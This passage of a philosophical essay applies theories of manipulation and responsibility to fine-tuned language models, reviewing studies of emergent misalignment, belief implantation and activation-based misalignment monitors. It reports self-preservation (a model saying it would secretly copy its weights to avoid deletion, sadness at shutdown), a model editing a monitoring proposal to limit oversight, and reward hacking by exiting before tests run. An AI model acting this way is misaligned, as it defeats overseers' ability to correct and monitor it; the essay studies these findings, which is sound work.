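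This conflicts less with Nadaf's results than it appears to. Nadaf compared three misaligned models and found that they had moved in nearly the same direction, but all three had trained on advice. Li and colleagues also found similar directions among models trained on advice or ordinary chat, and a difference only when one of the datasets was written as code. Changing the format while keeping the content, such as rewriting medical advice as code or code as advice, roughly halved the misalignment on average. A model might have a common representation of recklessness, as Nadaf found, even if not every dataset leads to it in the same way. The relation with distance looks like ordinary generalisation, which fits the accumulation account, but it would also arise if a character came out more strongly in settings similar to those where the model learned it.

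### The collapse of the persona model

Costa and Vicente suggest that a misaligned model has lost some of its ability to keep characters apart. They call this persona-model collapse. The persona model is whatever a language model uses to represent characters, tell them apart and stay in one of them. It deteriorates in a collapse, whereas on the inference account it works normally but selects a worse character.

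To test this, they asked models to play 100 different people, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times as each person. The original GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The insecure versions of all four models they tested were also less consistent when answering the same question again as the same person. Consistency fell by an average of 75% for the insecure versions and 60% for the secure ones.

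Much of the damage therefore comes with any fine-tuning of this kind, but harmful data adds to it. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-4o could still follow the instruction to reply with a single number, so the damage doesn't seem to come from poorer general ability. The insecure models also didn't answer like villains. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play a toxic character, the models' ratings for care and fairness went down, while the ratings of most insecure versions stayed high on almost everything.

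Costa and Vicente also looked for the collapse inside one model, Qwen3-235B, by giving it 1,000 character descriptions and counting how many independent directions it used to represent the differences between them. In the last layer, the insecure version used about 10% fewer than the original. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the insecure and secure versions differed by only half a percentage point, and each was trained only once. The behavioral evidence is stronger. Costa and Vicente see the two processes as compatible, since a model could move towards a darker character and also become worse at maintaining any character.

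The two cases are quite different for a theory of manipulation. A model that has taken on a new character resembles Sally, who acts coherently on her new values. A model whose persona machinery has collapsed is more like someone the psychologists have left unable to keep any values from one hour to the next. Her old values no longer guide what she does, so the manipulation is still global. But Matheson requires a coherent psychology, so he would have a reason to excuse her that does not apply to Sally.

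### Training a model against its beliefs

In all the cases so far, the training data was harmful, or would have been if someone had acted on it. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, show that harmless falsehoods can have the same effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. After training on the mildest errors in mathematics, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 4% of the time. After training on the worst, the figure was over 60%, with little loss of general ability.

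In every subject, the less likely the original model rated the answers to be true, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model gave wrong answers when it had to write them, but it still assigned more probability to the correct answer when it had to choose from a list. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

The experiment can't quite show that, because the answers a model finds hardest to believe are also the most absurd. Their next experiment deals with this better. For each of 12 recent facts that the model was confident about, they wrote two datasets asserting the same falsehood. In the first, the answers came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. In the second, they came from a model given a detailed story of a world in which the falsehood was true. The instructions did not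 appear in the training data. For 11 of the 12 facts, the second dataset caused less misalignment.

They also estimated what the model still believed, using a simple classifier that scores how true a statement appears to the model, based on its activations. Among the models trained on bare assertion, the more the truth survived in the activations, the more misaligned the model was. The correlation was 0.96 after excluding one fact, about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than the others would predict. Models trained with the story were less misaligned even when the truth had survived to the same degree, so belief isn't the whole explanation. The experiments cover only one method of fine-tuning and mainly one model, although the first result also held in a smaller Qwen model and in Gemma-4-31B.

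A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in either dataset, and comparing the data with known character traits did not show which version would do more harm.

The inference account offers a natural explanation of this. Someone who keeps asserting what he knows to be false is a liar, and liars are untrustworthy in other matters too. In the experiments with graded errors, the traits that increased most in the model's activations were dishonesty, overconfidence and a readiness to manipulate people. Surgeons gave Mele's Phil the opposite belief about gratitude and resentment, and he really did come to hold it. But a fine-tune meant to implant one belief may instead implant a habit of insincerity, which affects much more of what an agent says.

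### Narrow aims and shared structure

Philosophers who describe cases of local manipulation stipulate how much changes. We know that Carl keeps his commitment to avoiding snacks only because Mele tells us so. Such cases treat attitudes as separate items, so a manipulator can add one without changing the others. But if many of an agent's attitudes depend on one underlying structure, a manipulator who aims at a single attitude may have to alter that structure, and so change other attitudes too. A developer can choose to train a model on one subject, but only tests on other subjects can show whether the manipulation was local.

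*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures while it was playing a nerdy character. The habit spread to its other characters, and it began to mention goblins in conversations where they were out of place. Zhao and colleagues propose that a default character influences all the roles a model plays, so training that alters the default will spread to the other roles, while training that alters a distant role will stay there.

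To test the idea, they fine-tuned 120 models to show one of four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 different introductory instructions. The further an instruction moved the model from its default character before this training, the more the new behavior was confined to that instruction. The correlation was 0.72 for one starting model and 0.59 for the other. When they first moved a playful character closer to the default, what the model then learned in that character spread more widely. The models are small, and the study concerns spread between roles rather than between subjects. But it gives a reason to think that shared structure makes a narrow change harder, though not impossible.

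A change can also be broad without replacing the model's old values. The GPT-4o that Betley's group trained gave misaligned answers to 6% of the preregistered questions, and Carl gives in to about 5% of his urges. By that measure alone, the model's old dispositions guide it about as reliably as Carl's commitment guides him. This comparison makes the model look better than it should, because Carl's lapses all concern snacks and come from one added desire, while the model's lapses appear on subjects its training never mentioned. Still, an agent that answers well most of the time has not obviously lost its old values, and a single rate can't show whether they are weaker everywhere or absent in certain situations.

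Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that the old dispositions survive. They took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After about 120 examples, misaligned answers had almost disappeared. The same number of examples of correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. Secure code doesn't show a model how to respond to someone who is bored or short of money, so the model must have recovered most of its earlier conduct from something the first fine-tune had left in place. Similarly, if Sally's psychologists could restore her kindness by reminding her to lock the front door, we would doubt that they had erased it. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of bad behavior had not quite returned to their original level even after further training.

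## Measuring how far a fine-tune has spread

A developer can measure the spread of a fine-tune in five steps:

1. Name the intended change precisely enough to count how often it occurs.
2. Test the unaltered model, and a copy fine-tuned on harmless data.
3. Measure how often the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour in-domain.
4. Measure the same behaviour in several domains unlike the training data.
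5. Compare the in-domain change with the out-of-domain changes, and both with the harmless copy.

### The steps in practice

If a company fine-tunes an assistant to praise its customers' business plans, anyone can check whether an answer fails to mention a serious flaw, whereas "more encouraging" is too vague to count. Describing the change this specifically also determines which questions are in-domain. Domingues and colleagues used a strict rule to exclude in-domain questions. They sorted 3,202 test questions into 15 subject categories and, for each fine-tuned model, dropped every question whose subject appeared in even one training example. This removed about half of the questions when the training data covered many subjects.

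The unaltered model matters because it may already show the behaviour. Before any fine-tuning, the eight models in that study gave deceptive answers to between 40% and 70% of the questions that tested for deception. A rate that starts so high has little room to rise, so Domingues and colleagues divide each rise by the room available:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that the model now always shows the behaviour.

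The harmless copy shows how much the model would have changed after any fine-tuning on similar material. Ideally, it is trained on the same questions with good answers, as it was for 12 of the 13 harmful datasets. The exception was insecure code, whose harmless counterpart was secure code for different programming tasks. Over all eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues tested, the average shift was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 after harmless training. One model, Ministral-3-14B, shifted by 0.275 after training on the secure code, while no other harmless copy of any model shifted by more than 0.090. For that model, some of the apparent effect of insecure code may come from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

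With invented figures, the coaching company's results might look like this:

| Fails to mention a serious flaw | In business plans | In school essays |
|---|---|---|
| Released assistant | 15% | 10% |
| Copy fine-tuned on frank coaching | 13% | 12% |
| Copy fine-tuned on praise | 70% | 55% |
| Shift after training on praise | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The frank copy hardly shifted, so the praise must have caused most of the shift. The shift for essays is about three-quarters of the shift for business plans, so the fine-tune spread widely. But these figures describe one fine-tune, and the company might also want to know whether a milder one would have spread less.

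### A line from one domain to another

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied how far a fine-tune spreads by training many versions of five open models with between 7 and 14 billion weights. Some versions learned to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and others learned to flatter users who asked about law or medicine. Varying the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, produced versions that had barely learned the behaviour and versions that showed it almost every time. The researchers then tested each version in other domains, such as cooking and DIY repairs.

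For each pair of domains, plotting the out-of-domain rate against the in-domain rate gave points close to a straight line once both rates were converted with the probit transform. The probit transform replaces a rate with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve's area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84, and 20% becomes about −0.84. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a rate can't change much before reaching its limit. Going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% is a step of 1.1.

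Writing z for a transformed rate, the relation is:

z_out = α + β·z_in

The intercept α is the transformed out-of-domain rate of a model whose in-domain rate is 50%. The slope β is how much the transformed out-of-domain rate rises when the transformed in-domain rate rises by 1. If α is 0 and β is 1, the behaviour is equally common in both domains. If β is 0, the out-of-domain rate stays the same however thoroughly the model learns the behaviour in-domain.

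Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to 80% of medical questions after training on unsafe medical advice, and we want to predict its rate on DIY questions. Mukherjee and colleagues found a slope of 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers of the models and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Assume for illustration that both lines have an intercept of −0.5. For early-layer training, z_out is −0.5 + 0.63 × 0.84, or about 0.03, which converts back to a rate of 51%. For late-layer training it is −0.5 + 0.37 × 0.84, or about −0.19, which gives 43%. The same calculation for other in-domain rates gives:

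| In-domain rate | z_in | Predicted DIY rate, early layers | Predicted DIY rate, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.84 | 15% | 21% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 51% | 43% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 70% | 54% |

With equal intercepts, the lines cross at an in-domain rate of 50%, and below that rate the shallower line predicts more unsafe DIY advice. A low slope therefore doesn't guarantee a small spread, and the intercept also matters.

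Real intercepts probably differ. Mukherjee and colleagues paired early-layer and late-layer versions of the same model whose in-domain rates were within two percentage points. Where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, the out-of-domain rate was typically 28 points lower after late-layer training, compared with 8 points lower at 80% in the table. Over all 1,450 comparisons, which include many versions that had learned little, the typical difference was 2 points.

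### How far the line can be trusted

When training could change every layer, a single line for each pair of domains fitted all five models well. R², the share of the variation in the transformed out-of-domain rates that the line accounts for, was at least 0.9 in all 14 pairs in the main analysis.

Predicting results for a model that wasn't used to fit the line was harder. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the prediction was worse than guessing the model's average. The most striking problem was with OLMo-3-7B, whose slope from extreme sports to medicine was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. A developer could use a line fitted to other models for a rough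 estimate, but would need some measurements from their own model before relying on it.

A developer can't calculate a slope from one fine-tuned model, because it gives only one data point. The developer has to train several versions that learn the behaviour to different degrees to find it. This is worth doing if the developer plans to strengthen the in-domain behaviour later, because the slope estimates how that would affect behaviour in other domains.

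### What changes the slope

Developers often try to stop a model from learning more than they intended by restricting how much training can change it. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Low-rank training keeps the original weights frozen, and a lower rank allows only simpler changes. Mukherjee and colleagues varied both in a 14-billion-weight model, using ranks from 1 to 256, and the slopes for unsafe advice differed by no more than 0.13. These restrictions reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less within the training domain.

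The depth of the trained layers mattered more. The slope for unsafe advice was lower after late-layer than after early-layer training in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. For the model with 14 billion weights, late-layer slopes were typically 0.28 below those for training the whole model. The points fit the late-layer lines less closely, so those slopes are less exact.

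The depth effect also appeared in a task unrelated to personality. The researchers trained the same model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, scored its answers against reference answers, and again found steeper slopes for earlier layers, so the judging model is unlikely to have produced the pattern. They don't know what causes the effect. Activation steering was strongest in the middle layers, and its slope showed no consistent trend with depth, so the layers where steering best evokes a behaviour aren't necessarily those where training spreads it most.

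For flattery, by contrast, the out-of-domain rate was nearly equal to the in-domain rate, whichever layers the researchers trained. They suggest that flattery spreads more easily than unsafe advice. Another explanation is that changing the subject doesn't take flattery out of its domain. In their sample training questions about both law and medicine, a user gives his name and states a mistaken belief. If the model learned to agree with people who do that, a financial question in the same form is still within the domain of that habit. The coaching company should therefore expect a habit of praise to appear whenever a user seems attached to an idea, and should also test situations where nobody is seeking approval.

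### Measurements inside the model

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, allow a developer to look for a change without reading the model's answers. They are directions of the kind that researchers use for activation steering, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract one automatically from nothing more than a description of a trait. If d is such a direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the model's average activation over a fixed set of prompts, then:

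drift = (h after − h before) · d

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding up the results. The drift is how far fine-tuning has moved the model along the trait's direction. Before training, researchers can make a similar comparison for each training example to find the ones likely to change the model's character.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that a fine-tune that adds the same vector to the activations on every input is equivalent to steering. It proposes that such a vector gives access to patterns of behaviour already encoded in the weights. If that's right, the drift indicates how far a fine-tune has pushed the model towards those patterns, but is a much weaker indicator of what the model has newly learned.

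Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven directions at once: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They extracted the directions from each model before fine-tuning it. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and recorded its drift in each direction. A statistical model, fitted to earlier fine-tunes on four other datasets, then used the seven numbers to predict how often the fine-tuned model would give misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the prediction was above 6%.

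On 468 snapshots from fine-tunes on three new datasets, this monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous ones (those above the threshold) and raised 5 false alarms on the other 251. A single persona vector for evil missed 8 and raised 64 false alarms. Seven directions for traits unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, missed 37% of the dangerous snapshots. The choice of traits evidently matters, and one direction isn't enough to distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one.

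In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on either dangerous advice about extreme sports or safe answers to the same questions. In two of the four models, the total drift after safe training was 65% and 72% of the drift after dangerous training. Yet misaligned answers stayed below 0.5% after safe training and reached between 7% and 26% after dangerous training. A model's activations can move a long way without noticeably changing its behavior, so a developer who measured only the size of the drift would overestimate the manipulation. The pattern across the seven traits distinguished safe from dangerous training much better.

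The monitor takes fewer resources than collecting and judging answers at every stage, but it seldom gives early warning. Across 24 dangerous fine-tunes, it raised the alarm before the misalignment rate crossed the threshold in 4, at the same snapshot in 16 and afterwards in 4. It also does not transfer reliably to new models. On one with 14 billion weights, it missed every dangerous snapshot until Nghiem and colleagues refitted it, and then it missed 16%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when the fine-tune began.

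These methods depend on the directions keeping their meaning during fine-tuning. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether a model's map of traits survives fine-tuning, and reports that the standard method can't extract a direction for some traits. The monitor's designers fitted it to a judging model's scores, so it will tend to reproduce that model's mistakes and isn't independent evidence of misalignment.

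### Errors in the measurement

A set of test questions can miss some of the changes caused by a fine-tune. Averaged over eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code caused no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions from Betley's group, but it caused a shift of 0.18 towards discriminatory answers. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had the same rate of misaligned answers to those questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours measured. The rate reflected the total amount of change fairly well, but it was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed.

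Small differences in wording matter too. When Li and colleagues added a few random word fragments to the end of the same questions, the scores for how evil the answers were varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100 on average. The choice of questionnaire can also change whether harmless training appears to affect the model. Costa and Vicente found that training on secure code made GPT-4o choose extreme ratings much more often on a questionnaire about morality. On a personality questionnaire, the share of extreme ratings was 30% before fine-tuning, 27% after training on secure code and 60% after training on insecure code. Insecure code appeared harmful on both questionnaires, but secure code appeared harmful only on the one about morality.

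The judging model is another source of error. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. Mukherjee and colleagues classified 25.4% of more than 547,000 answers as unsafe using their own instructions for judging unsafe advice, but only 4.3% using the older rubric from Betley's group. The slopes from medicine to DIY stayed between 0.56 and 0.70 whichever judge and instructions they used, so a comparison within one study is more trustworthy than a rate taken from it. People should also check a sample of the judgements. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a check of 320 answers, in which the judge caught 85% of the misaligned answers that people had identified and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest.

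Fine-tuning can also damage a model, and a judge may mistake broken text for a trait. Mukherjee and colleagues labelled incoherent answers separately and discarded any test in which they made up at least a quarter of the total. Removing such answers is necessary, but if a fine-tuned model often produces nonsense, the answers that remain may not be typical of it. Domingues and colleagues therefore also tested knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following. Ministral-3-14B had the largest average shift towards misalignment, and its scores on these tests fell by almost 7 percentage points, so lost ability may explain part of the shift.

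Odd but harmless data can also have a measurable effect. After Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on unpopular tastes in art and music, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover after a few good examples, but when the researchers evened out the lengths of the answers in the training data, they found that length had largely explained the quick recovery. This is a reason for some caution about the rapid recovery that Wang and colleagues saw in GPT-4o.

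Testing too few domains can make a change look wider or narrower than it is. Li and colleagues found that misalignment faded with distance from the training data, so "out-of-domain" is a matter of degree. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests of unsafe advice, every domain involved people asking for advice, so their slopes may overstate how far unsafe medical training would spread to fiction or programming. A developer should test both near and remote domains. They should also vary the surrounding instructions, because some changes appear only under particular prompts.

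### From a rate to a value

Gupta and colleagues distinguish between evidence of what a model does, what its behaviour causes, and why it behaves that way. Even an accurate slope is evidence only of the first, so it doesn't reveal the wants and beliefs that make up a value. A model might give unsafe DIY advice because it has stopped caring about users' safety, forgotten which repairs are dangerous, or learned to sound confident.

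A slope also measures how many subjects a behaviour reaches, not how many attitudes changed. A person who acquired a single strong wish to please everyone would flatter people about their health, their money and their poetry. Her slope would be close to 1, yet by McKenna's definition the manipulation could still be local. Conversely, Sally would probably give the same gardening advice before and after the psychologists' visit, so a test confined to gardening would not detect that nearly everything she valued had been replaced. Measuring several traits, as Domingues and colleagues did, gives a better estimate of how much of a value system has changed. In their data the eight behaviours mostly rose and fell together, with one common factor accounting for 78% of the variation. That could reflect one change with many effects or many changes that happen together, and the rates alone aren't enough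 to determine which.

Rates bear more directly on how easily the model can still refrain. If it gives unsafe DIY advice 51% of the time, it gives acceptable advice in nearly half of the sampled answers, which is close to the proportion that Montminy and Tinney use to judge how hard it was for Plum to do the right thing. To apply Mele's condition, we also need to know whether an old value enables the agent to refrain. A developer could look for one by strengthening the reasons for caution, for example by having the user mention a child in the house or a previous electric shock. If the unsafe rate falls as sharply as it does in the released assistant, the old concern for safety is probably still guiding some of the answers. If it stays at 51%, the acceptable answers may be due more to chance than to anything the model still values.

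## Implanting a single belief

A fine-tuned model may give unsafe DIY advice only because it is wrong about which repairs are dangerous. The fine-tune then looks as if it has added one false belief and left everything else alone, which is as local as any manipulation could be. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that nobody can implant a single belief without changing anything else.

### The brother in Cleveland

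Dennett's *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975) supposes, for the sake of argument, that brains store beliefs as sentences in a code. A scientist who can write the code rewires Tom, an only child, so that he believes he has an older brother living in Cleveland. A friend in a bar asks Tom whether he has any siblings. Tom mentions the brother, and the friend asks for the brother's name.

Tom might be startled and take it back, because he has no brother and can't think why he said so. Or he might admit that he knows nothing about this brother and still maintain that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. In the first case the belief disappears as soon as Tom thinks about it, and in the second he is only repeating a sentence. Dennett concludes that the scientist could wire in this belief only by wiring in many others that fit with it. In Dennett's talk *How Does the Brain Store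 Beliefs?*, the patient might invent the others himself, such as that the brother is called Alfonso and drives a taxi. Holism is the philosophical view that beliefs exist only in connected groups.

If Dennett is right, local manipulation can't implant just one belief. Either the implanted attitude connects with the agent's other beliefs, and the manipulator has changed much more than one attitude, or it stays cut off and isn't a belief.

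The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because it depends on counting beliefs. As Dennett himself remarks, someone who knows that New York is larger than Boston also believes that New York is not on the moon. By that count, even learning a trivial fact from a newspaper adds endless beliefs, so the number of beliefs can't be what makes a manipulation global. The definition used here depends on whether the agent's values survive. Tom could come to believe that he has a brother, along with a name for him and thirty childhood memories, and still care about everything he cared about before. He might start sending birthday cards to Cleveland, but only because he already thought that families should keep in touch.

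The Cleveland belief is also unusually hard to fit in with Tom's other beliefs, since most of his childhood memories contradict it. Dennett mentions that a line in Chekhov about Balzac being married in Berditchev stuck in his mind without becoming one of his beliefs. If a surgeon had turned it into a belief, Dennett could have defended it and drawn conclusions from it, but hardly anything in his life would have depended on it. So a belief can be well integrated and still change very little.

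Other beliefs change a great deal. Someone who comes to believe that her neighbour is poisoning the well will treat him very differently, even though her values haven't changed. Mele also holds that valuing something partly consists in believing it is good, so a manipulator who implants that belief has already supplied part of a new value. For a fine-tuned model, we therefore need to know how much else an implanted belief changes, including whether it changes what the model wants.

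### From editing facts to inventing documents

Early methods for changing what a model believes resembled the rewiring of Tom. Researchers located the part of a network associated with a fact, such as the right temperature for baking a cake, and overwrote it. They then checked mainly whether the model repeated the new fact. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues examined the "ripple effects" of an edit, meaning the other answers that should change as a result.

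Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a more recent editing method, AlphaEdit, and found that it often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented texts written as if a claim were true, worked best in their tests. The method has since become common in AI safety research.

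The researchers first write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. The description settles questions that the claim alone would leave open, such as whether the year would be a different length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. Another model then plans, writes and revises a variety of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, and they put a marker at the start of each invented document. Without the marker and the ordinary pages, the model tends to bring up the claim when nobody has asked about it.

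The method deliberately does what Dennett said the scientist would have to do, which is to supply the surrounding beliefs as well.

### How deep an implanted belief goes

Slocum and colleagues call an implanted claim a belief if the model treats it like facts it learned in pretraining. They measure how closely it does so, which they call belief depth, by testing whether the model uses the claim in only loosely related tasks (generality), whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether its activations represent the claim as they represent true statements.

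Researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. To test whether the model would apply the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write software for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test whether it would keep the belief when challenged, they told it that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

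The invented documents produced beliefs that usually passed all three tests. Stating the claim in the prompt also affected the model's work on related tasks, but the model gave the claim up under pressure. The documents were least effective with claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the cubic law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This model is a little like the Tom who contradicts himself, except that it reasons competently with the claim as long as nobody challenges it.

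In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers looked for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one for most claims, but not for any event dated after the model's training data ended, or for three of the five plausible earlier events. A difference in the activations doesn't prove disbelief, because the invented documents also differ from ordinary text in style. Still, claims that fit the model's existing knowledge seem much easier to implant.

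Implanting one belief can also affect unrelated ones, such as beliefs about what exists. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models that had each learned a single false claim in this way whether various things were real or fictional. They scored the models by subtracting the average probability of "real" for fictional things from the average for real ones, so a perfect score is 1. For invented names, the score fell from 0.938 to 0.620, although three tests of general ability showed no loss.

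A belief that passes the tests of depth may not influence later learning as expected. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any test can run. After this training, the model described reward hacking favourably, kept to this view in debate and approved of its own hacks. The researchers then rewarded it for hacking on coding problems. If it saw nothing wrong with hacking, learning to hack should not have made it worse in other ways. But its misalignment scores afterwards ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never read the documents.

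A different set of documents did affect later learning. These linked reward hacking with judging acts by their consequences, a connection the original model did not make. After the model had learned to hack, it used that kind of moral reasoning far more often. Jose and Stastny infer that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. They tested one model and one training environment, and far more text might have had a different effect. Still, their result is a case that Dennett's dilemma doesn't mention, in which an implanted belief has many of the right connections but an old, opposing connection remains.

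### Moral persons and conscious machines

The beliefs most likely to affect a model's values are beliefs about things like itself. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents about a 2027 report in which a fictional research consortium concludes that leading AI systems able to work on long tasks are moral persons, whose interests others must take into account. The researcher then ran eight of Slocum and colleagues' tests, comparing the implanted claim with a version in which the consortium reached the opposite conclusion. The trained model scored highly on belief depth, and so did the original model when the claim was in its prompt.

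The fine-tuned model's conduct changed in some situations and not in others. The researcher asked both models 50 questions about an AI system that had stolen from its user because it resented unpaid, degrading work. The original model almost never sided with the system, while the fine-tuned model sided with it in 38% of its answers. Putting the claim in the prompt had a much larger effect than fine-tuning the model on it.

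Next, another model played out seven longer scenarios with the fine-tuned model, five times each. In one, an interview about the welfare of AI systems, the fine-tuned model called itself a moral person, although the report in its training covered only certain systems from 2027. In one run it also said that it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. It would not disable its own shutdown, which it thought would wrongly take control away from the operator.

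Five other scenarios set human interests against those of AI systems, but less directly. In one, the model could make unauthorised payments to a system that complained about working without pay. In another, it had to choose whether a human or an AI system would receive scarce help. The fine-tuned model behaved much like the original in all five. The researcher set aside the seventh scenario, in which the fine-tuned model kept inventing the results of actions it had not taken.

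The researcher suspects that the model needed a cue, such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon", before it drew on what it had learned. People's beliefs can be patchy in a similar way. Someone may know that the clocks went forward last night and still arrive an hour late. The evidence is thin, with only five conversations per scenario and often four for the original model. The judging model also marked the fine-tuned model down for inventing the consortium, even though the fine-tuned model had been trained to believe the consortium existed.

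A smaller dataset led to broader changes in GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which it said that it was conscious and had feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. They tested 20 preferences that did not appear in the examples. The model sometimes said it was sad about being shut down, objected to people monitoring its reasoning and wanted more autonomy. When invited to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI systems' reasoning, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring.

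Not every preference changed. For example, the model showed no clear new wish for a physical body. It also stayed helpful, and acted on its new preferences only when asked for its own contribution. The same training had weaker effects on two open models, while telling the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious had much stronger effects. This suggests that some of the change may be role-play. The examples taught the model to make a claim, not necessarily to believe it. But if it did acquire a belief, this is the clearest case of a belief that also changed what a model wants.

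In these experiments, the belief that came with a whole invented world had the narrower effects. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues similarly found that a coherent story usually did less harm than bare assertion. Dennett's Tom is harmless when he only repeats his sentence about Cleveland, but implanting an unsupported assertion in a language model may be riskier than implanting a coherent story. A developer who wants to keep a change of belief local therefore has some reason to implant related beliefs as well.

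### Responsibility for acting on the belief

Suppose a company uses invented documents to make a medical assistant believe that a harmful dose of a painkiller is safe. The assistant recommends that dose to a patient, still wanting the patient to recover. A nurse who trusted a misprinted label would do the same, and her ignorance would excuse her under any theory of manipulation. Blame usually requires some awareness of what one is doing, or that it is wrong, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* includes both among the beliefs that may matter. Mele, Frankfurt and Talbert can all accept this excuse, because none of their tests requires blaming someone for an innocent mistake. The excuse also doesn't depend on how much of the assistant the company changed.

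The excuse fails if the assistant ought to have known better. An essay reprinted in Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1981) uses Tom's case to show when this happens. If a moment's reflection would have dispelled his belief that he has a brother, Tom is responsible for any rash act he bases on it, because people ought to examine the relevant beliefs before doing anything important. If he contradicts himself and can't see it, his reason is too damaged for him to be responsible. If his false beliefs fit together and his reason is intact, he is excused only if a reasonable person taking normal care would not have discovered the fraud.

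Robustness tests help show whether an assistant meets that last condition. An assistant that keeps to the false dose after four turns of good counterargument could hardly have found the mistake by taking ordinary care, but one that drops the belief at the first challenge should have checked it. So the more deeply a company implants a false belief, the better the assistant's excuse, much as De Marco found with interventions on offenders.

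Dennett treats a forged document differently from tampering with the brain, because forgery exploits a person's ability to reason and leaves it undamaged. Training on invented documents is hard to classify. An algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights without the assistant ever evaluating the documents, which resembles surgery. But the assistant learned the correct doses of other drugs in the same way, from texts that took them for granted. If the method alone made a belief inauthentic, almost none of the assistant's knowledge of the world would be its own. Forgery therefore seems the better comparison, at least when the claim is plausible and the documents are varied.

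The theories disagree more when the belief also changes what the model wants, as with the GPT-4.1 that said it was conscious and edited the monitoring proposal. Mele's condition would not excuse this model, because its old helpfulness still guided most of what it did and could have led it to leave the proposal alone. Haji and Cuypers might excuse it, since the training altered the standards by which it judges reasons without engaging its capacity to assess them. De Marco would consider it somewhat less responsible, depending on how central the new preferences were and how easily it could resist them. Talbert and Frankfurt could still hold it responsible, and Pereboom would judge it no differently from the medical assistant.

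On Waller's view, the company's intentions matter too. The medical assistant gave the advice its company intended it to give, so it would deserve less blame than the same assistant misled by accident. Nothing suggests that the researcher in the moral-persons experiment wanted the model to copy itself in secret, so if it did, Waller's conditions would not reduce its responsibility.

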